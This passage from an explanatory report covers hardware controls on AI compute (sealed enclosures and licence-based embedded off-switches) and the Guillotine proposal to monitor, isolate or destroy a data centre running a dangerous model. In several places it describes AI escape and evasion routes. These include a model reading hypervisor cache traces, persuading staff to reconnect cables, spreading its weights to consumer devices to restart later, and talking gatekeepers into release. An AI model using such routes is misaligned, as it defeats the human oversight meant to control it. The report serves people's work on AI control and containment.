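An enclosure around a single chip has the smallest surface for an attacker to target. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to develop because its designers can largely ignore how each accelerator is built, but it has more surface to defend, and one successful break-in exposes every accelerator inside.

Repairs are the main argument against large enclosures, since for security nobody should be able to open one after it has been sealed. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s for 54 days and recorded 466 interruptions. It attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If hardware caused 350 interruptions in total, there was one for every

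16,000 × 54 / 350 ≈ 2,470 chip-days

or nearly seven years of use per chip. The table applies this rate to the NVL72's layout, with four accelerators in a tray and 72 in a rack.

| Sealed unit | Accelerators | Average time between hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Nearly 7 years |
| Tray | 4 | 20 months |
| Rack | 72 | 5 weeks |

These figures probably overstate the need for repairs, because a restart fixes some faults. Even so, a sealed rack would have to keep working with several failed accelerators. Its makers could include spare accelerators, just as solid-state drives include spare memory. Spares are easier to use in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's grid-like networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

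A sealed case also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single NVIDIA B200. An enclosure between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure could include the cooling plate, but then air or liquid has to cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, while radio sensors detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe runs through the wall.

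### Thousands of locks on one chip

A guarantee processor is a single component, so an attacker who disables it without setting off the enclosure defeats the whole lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across the accelerator instead. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control a simple but necessary function, such as part of the addition logic or a switch that routes data. A block that lacks permission would stop working, making the chip's results useless.

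Permission comes in the form of licences. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then adds a number of operations to its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops when none is left. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse a licence.

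The chip therefore needs no command to switch off. Petrie chose this design because a stolen chip may be in an unknown, shielded room without an internet connection, where no command could reach it.

Suppose an attacker can bypass a block without damaging the chip 99 times out of 100, and each attempt is independent. The chance of bypassing 1,000 blocks in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one in 23,000

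This would be a strong defence against physical tampering, because an attacker would have to tamper with each block separately. But the blocks share a design and a signing authority, so a flaw in the signature method or a stolen signing key would defeat all 1,000 blocks at once. Petrie recommends mixing blocks that use different signature methods, including some that do not need random numbers and some that use no cryptography.

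In his sketch of a block without cryptography, the block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and the block requests 50 of them for each licence. After five years of monthly licences, with some extra for restarts, an eavesdropper might have seen half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new request. There are 2²⁵ possible combinations, which would take about a year to try at one guess per second. This is weak by the standards of cryptography, but a quantum computer would not help an attacker break it.

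Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion. Reliability is a greater concern than space, because every block can also stop a legitimate calculation. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing in a way that blocks calculations, about 1 per cent of chips would stop working every year. Petrie expects the usual methods for making chip components reliable to keep this risk under control.

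Licences also create traffic in both directions, which is awkward for an airgapped data centre. Petrie estimates the outgoing random numbers at about 10 kilobytes. If 100,000 chips each sent that much once a day, they would send a gigabyte a day, enough to carry out 2 terabytes of weights in about five and a half years. Inspectors could not easily tell the random numbers from encrypted secrets. FlexHEG licences avoid this problem because they can enter through a data diode.

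### What exists and how long the rest would take

Confidential computing and small sealed modules for keys are already on the market. Most of the rest existed only on paper in 2025, including the embedded off-switch, which nobody had yet put on a chip. In his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) described attestation as a patchwork that might one day cover a whole data centre, together with its cameras and door locks. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, which can help identify what kind of work the accelerator is doing. This is far short of an enclosure that can destroy an accelerator.

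Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise found that nobody had built or stress-tested many of the technologies that states would need to check one another's AI work. They expect that it will remain possible to circumvent on-chip features and devices attached to chips until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

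Petrie and Aarne estimate that outside researchers could develop a working flexHEG system for leading accelerators for $10 million to $100 million. Its enclosure would show evidence of tampering but would not destroy the chip. Adapting existing seals and sensors would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing the guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40. If the parts proved easy to fit to existing hardware, data centres could have them within two to four years.

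Building flexHEG into new accelerators would be more secure but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They were aiming for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the system could be part of the data centres now under construction. Even if manufacturers had begun work when the report appeared in April 2025, unprotected chips would have remained useful at the frontier until about the start of 2029 on the shortest estimate.

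No estimate exists for the price of a finished device. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate paying an extra 1 to 2 per cent normally, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support.

### Who could switch off everybody's chips

One reason to give AI chips an off-switch is that they may be stolen or diverted. Petrie argues that commercial pressure will put powerful chips in countries and buildings with little oversight. The risks may also change suddenly, for instance if a company discovers that a common way of training AI produces dangerous systems. Licences would then let governments act within days, without having to find every chip. Better control over how chips are used might also replace broader restrictions. Baker and colleagues point out that US export controls block harmless uses of AI chips as well as the military uses they target.

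NVIDIA objects that a built-in off-switch would give every chip the same vulnerability. Anyone who found a flaw in it, or obtained the right key, could disable chips in legitimate use. The off-switch would then be a common cause of failure for all the hospitals, banks and laboratories that depend on these chips.

The flexHEG designers share some of this concern. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might hide weaknesses in the system to sabotage one another's accelerators, by stopping them or introducing subtle errors, as Stuxnet did with centrifuges. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper sensors and the destruction mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message from outside can trigger them.

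If engineers can achieve that separation, it would largely remove the risk of a hacker blowing the fuses of a million chips at once. But because the sensors respond to temperature, a hacker who took over a building's cooling system might still be able to heat the enclosures until the sensors reacted. Designers would have to set the temperature limits wide enough to rule this out, which would also let a physical intruder change the temperature more without triggering the sensors.

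The separation does not protect against a guarantee processor that stops the accelerator because an update has not arrived. It offers no protection against embedded off-switches, which are meant to let an authority stop chips remotely. The authority could withhold licences for political reasons. Petrie also acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently. He recommends keeping backups in several places inside hardware security modules, requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The owners of nuclear weapons also had to decide how many copies of their codes to keep.

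A longer licence lets a data centre run for longer without contact with the authority, but it also gives a thief more use of a stolen chip. If a licence lasts a week, each gets up to a week. Power cuts are a harder problem, because the allowance in every block returns to zero when the chip loses power. A storm that cut off both electricity and communications would leave the data centre unable to restart until new licences arrived. Petrie suggests delivering them by satellite link or carrying them in on storage devices.

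NVIDIA's chips already share one secret, the key that signs their firmware. Someone who stole it could sign harmful firmware that every chip of that type would accept, but would still have to get the firmware onto the chips. A chip with an off-switch, by contrast, stops if its owner does nothing. NVIDIA's objection is therefore serious for licences but weak against an enclosure that erases keys only when someone opens it.

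Petrie and Aarne discuss a compromise in which a chip without permission would slow down instead of stopping, and no later update could reduce the guaranteed speed. If that speed is high, the restriction achieves little, and if it is low, the owner is hardly better off than with a chip that stops. A security flaw in the slow mode could also last for the life of the chip, because fixing it would require the owner's cooperation.

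## Guillotine: a proposal to disconnect or destroy an AI data centre

A chip that destroys itself when opened protects against thieves and dishonest owners. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes something similar for a whole data centre, to protect against the AI model running inside. The system, called Guillotine, would monitor a powerful model, restrict it if it misbehaves and, as a last resort, burn or flood the building.

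There is no public sign that anyone has built Guillotine, and a full version would need new kinds of processor. The design also covers only models that have finished training, so it would not contain one that becomes dangerous during training.

### Separating the model from its guard

A hypervisor is software that runs other programs and controls what they can reach. It normally shares a processor with those programs, and its activity can leave traces in the shared memory caches that they can detect. A model might use such traces to work out how the hypervisor operates. Guillotine therefore gives the hypervisor its own processor cores and memory. The model's cores have no wiring to that memory, but the hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, read their memory or cut their power.

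The model has no direct connection to networks, disks or accelerators either. It has to write each request to a shared area of memory, where the hypervisor can record, change or block it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, calls the design "air-gapped", but in normal operation the model can exchange data with the outside world through these monitored channels. The hypervisor identifies itself to every computer it contacts, so that the other side can treat its traffic with suspicion. It also rejects connections from other Guillotine systems, to stop models from improving one another.

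A separate detector checks whether the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues suggest several methods, such as looking for suspicious patterns in the model's internal calculations, but do not choose one. The detector is the least developed part of the design, and the physical measures are of little use if neither it nor a person detects the danger.

### Six levels of isolation

| Level | What happens | How to undo it |
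|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works through monitored channels | – |
| Probation | The hypervisor limits inputs or outputs, or records more | Change the settings |
| Severed | The model loses all its channels but stays switched on | Restore the channels |
| Offline | Power goes off, and switches physically disconnect the cables | Reconnect and restart |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the mechanism damages the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
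| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Rebuild |

Seven administrators share a control console with its own wiring to the hypervisor's cores. Any three can move the model to a stricter level, but it takes five to relax the restrictions. The software can also tighten the restrictions, but cannot relax them. The system goes offline if the hypervisor fails one of its own checks, or if the console and the hypervisor stop receiving regular signals from each other. A broken cable would therefore cause an outage but would not free the model.

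These voting rules favour safety, which makes sense when a mistaken restriction only causes delay. But Mickens and colleagues make no exception for destruction. Three administrators can have the building flooded, just as they can order extra record-keeping, and the five votes needed to reverse a decision cannot restore destroyed equipment. It is also unclear from the published rules whether only people can order this step.

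Requiring five votes for destruction would be an easy improvement. It would make a dishonest group large enough to give the order far less likely, as with the root key's officers. Five administrators would be harder to assemble than three, but three could still cut the power.

### What destruction adds to switching off

The severed level is best for finding out what went wrong, because investigators can still examine the model's memory. However, it relies on the hypervisor working correctly. The offline level does not rely on the hypervisor, but it cuts the power, which clears the working memory and much of the evidence.

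Damaging the cables mainly delays reconnection. A model may have persuaded a member of staff to help it, and that person could plug an intact cable back in within seconds. Replacing a damaged one takes longer, and colleagues are more likely to notice.

Cutting the power stops the model, so destroying the equipment by fire or flooding helps mainly if the power switches fail, or if somebody is likely to seize the site and start the model again. If the owner also wants to make the stored weights unreadable, erasing their encryption key is faster and doesn't damage the building.

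A full test of the destructive mechanism would destroy a data centre. Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to check in person that it is in good order. An inspector can find an empty water tank or a dead battery, but cannot tell whether the flood would stop every machine quickly enough. A mechanism in good order can still act too slowly, as on Starship, where every charge fired but the rocket did not break up at once.

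### Three conditions for a last resort

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that an off switch works only if people identify the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Destroying a data centre has to meet the same conditions, and someone must also be willing to order it.

Destroying a data centre stops a model only if the model is not running anywhere else. According to Vox, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so they would keep running if one were destroyed. A backup in a safe is a less urgent problem because it does nothing until someone runs it, but a copy of the model would remain after the building was destroyed.

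Copies the model made itself would be harder to find. In a thought experiment in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes a model that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a program there to restart it when the authorities relax their controls. Running a large model that way would be very slow, but the example shows why switching off known computers may not end an incident.

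The time available to use an off switch depends on how fast the model's weights can be copied out of the data centre. At 10 gigabytes per second, a 2-terabyte model could be copied out in under four minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, the example cap in the draft SL5 standard, less than a ten-thousandth of it would get out in half an hour. A bandwidth cap therefore makes every kind of off switch more useful, because it gives people time to decide before the weights are out.

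They may need that time to work out what is happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acted as the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack. RAND told them only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The organisers chose that delay, so it is not evidence of how long a real investigation would take. But real advisers would also need to know who was behind the attack, because destroying a data centre would achieve nothing if the attack came from somewhere else.

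Supposedly isolated AI tests reached outside systems in 2026. After the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the model, encrypted its weights and paused a training run, according to the blog of the software company MindStudio. OpenAI also introduced a 30-minute limit for responding to severe alerts. These measures were all reversible, so OpenAI could act before it fully understood the cause.

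### What a false trigger would destroy

One of the largest AI data centres in operation is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips that belong to Amazon. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimated its capital cost at $39.3 billion in October 2026, based partly on satellite images and permits. That figure and the $31.2 billion given for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* both work out at about $38 million per megawatt of computing power. The cost estimate is therefore at least as uncertain as the power estimate. About 80 per cent of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Applied to New Carlisle's cost, that factor gives a range of roughly $28 billion to $55 billion.

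If a mechanism that could destroy the whole site had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false trigger each year, the expected financial loss would be about $39 million a year. A false trigger could also kill staff through fire or flooding, and customers would lose a service that some of them depend on. Replacement would be slow, since Epoch AI estimates that the first 16 buildings took 22 months to go from early foundations to operation, and a new site would need hundreds of thousands of chips.

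The owner could limit the damage from a false trigger by giving each building its own mechanism. New Carlisle has 18 buildings in use, so a false trigger would destroy about $2.2 billion of equipment on average. But 18 independent mechanisms would trigger falsely about 18 times as often as a single equally reliable one, so the expected loss would be about the same. A model running across several buildings would also survive unless the mechanisms in all of them worked.

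A false shutdown is far cheaper. If the site's value is spread over five years, a day of unnecessary downtime wastes

$39.3 billion / (5 × 365) ≈ $21.5 million

The owner could therefore afford more than 1,800 false one-day shutdowns for the price of destroying the site once by mistake. A detector that only cuts the power can be much more sensitive, so it will miss fewer real emergencies. If the response is to destroy the site, the people in charge will want to be nearly certain before they act, as the officers on the Pueblo may have done, so they are more likely to miss a real emergency.

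### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction for society as a whole. A circuit breaker acts automatically and is easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. It suits accidents in which AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow, because breaking the connection ends the problem. If the breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems. After a disconnection, the systems should restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay in it until their owners understand what happened.

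Gruetzemacher recommends responding to a model that is actively resisting control with deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. The mildest of his three classes covers measures confined to one data centre, which would include even Guillotine's immolation. The most severe class involves shutting down power grids and other critical infrastructure, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable at that level because of the harm a false alarm would cause.

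An off switch in the chips would also work on stolen hardware, though Petrie acknowledges that flaws in it could block legitimate use. Some strategists have instead suggested that rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that such threats are not credible, because neither side could hit hundreds of targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would also hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, whereas a company can inspect its own data centre before destroying it.

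### Can containment hold a superintelligence?

The most ambitious purpose of such a system would be to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Lisa Thiergart, who led the work on the SL5 draft, said in her talk *Security* that no system specification could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions. She offered no proof of either claim. The value of the extra time also depends on what other developers do with it, since containing one company's model does not contain a rival's.

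Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, is more hopeful about an AI of roughly human ability. He models containment on the layers of a nuclear power plant and lists about 30 measures that a developer could combine. Even if each failed nine times in ten, the chance that all would fail is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

or about 4 per cent. This assumes that the failures are independent. If a tenth of each measure's failures came from a cause shared by all of them, the common-cause formula would give

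0.1 × 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.9)³⁰ ≈ 0.092

or about 9 per cent. The true share could be much higher, because a model clever enough to defeat one measure is more likely to defeat the next. Turchin himself thinks the measures would probably fail against a superintelligence.

He also wants people to use such an AI rarely. If each use had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 uses safely. At the same risk, a million uses a day would cause about 100 catastrophes a day. Companies cannot limit use this strictly for models they sell access to, but they could for an unreleased model. Turchin expects a full containment system to take years to build and cost billions of dollars. He also warns that, as in Sagan's account of overcompensation, the system might encourage its owners to try more dangerous experiments.

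In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that some safeguards might work even against a superintelligence, because they rely on limits that no amount of intelligence removes. One of their examples is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so greater intelligence would not help an attacker identify the right one. The attacker would have to steal the key or persuade someone to reveal it, and either attempt might fail or attract attention. The hypothesis concerns protecting targets outside the data centre more than keeping the AI inside.

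*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to their work, objects that people have already defeated several of the recommended safeguards, including airgaps. Its example is Stuxnet, which people carried across an airgap without breaking any law of physics. The objection is therefore weak against the physical limits themselves, but it applies strongly to any system that people have to operate. The reply also argues that the repeated security reviews RAND calls for could take years, which would be too slow if AI improved suddenly.

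Both sides see some promise in requiring several people to agree. The reply cites role-playing experiments in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and often talked a gatekeeper into releasing him. Under Guillotine's rules, he would have needed to persuade five people, which is harder, but an argument that works on one of them may work on the others.

*Option control* examines a more pessimistic hypothesis, that once an AI is superintelligent, only another superintelligent AI could stop it from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. If this is true, Guillotine would have to act before an AI became superintelligent. Turchin draws the same practical conclusion from his own model, and recommends containment to stop an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence.
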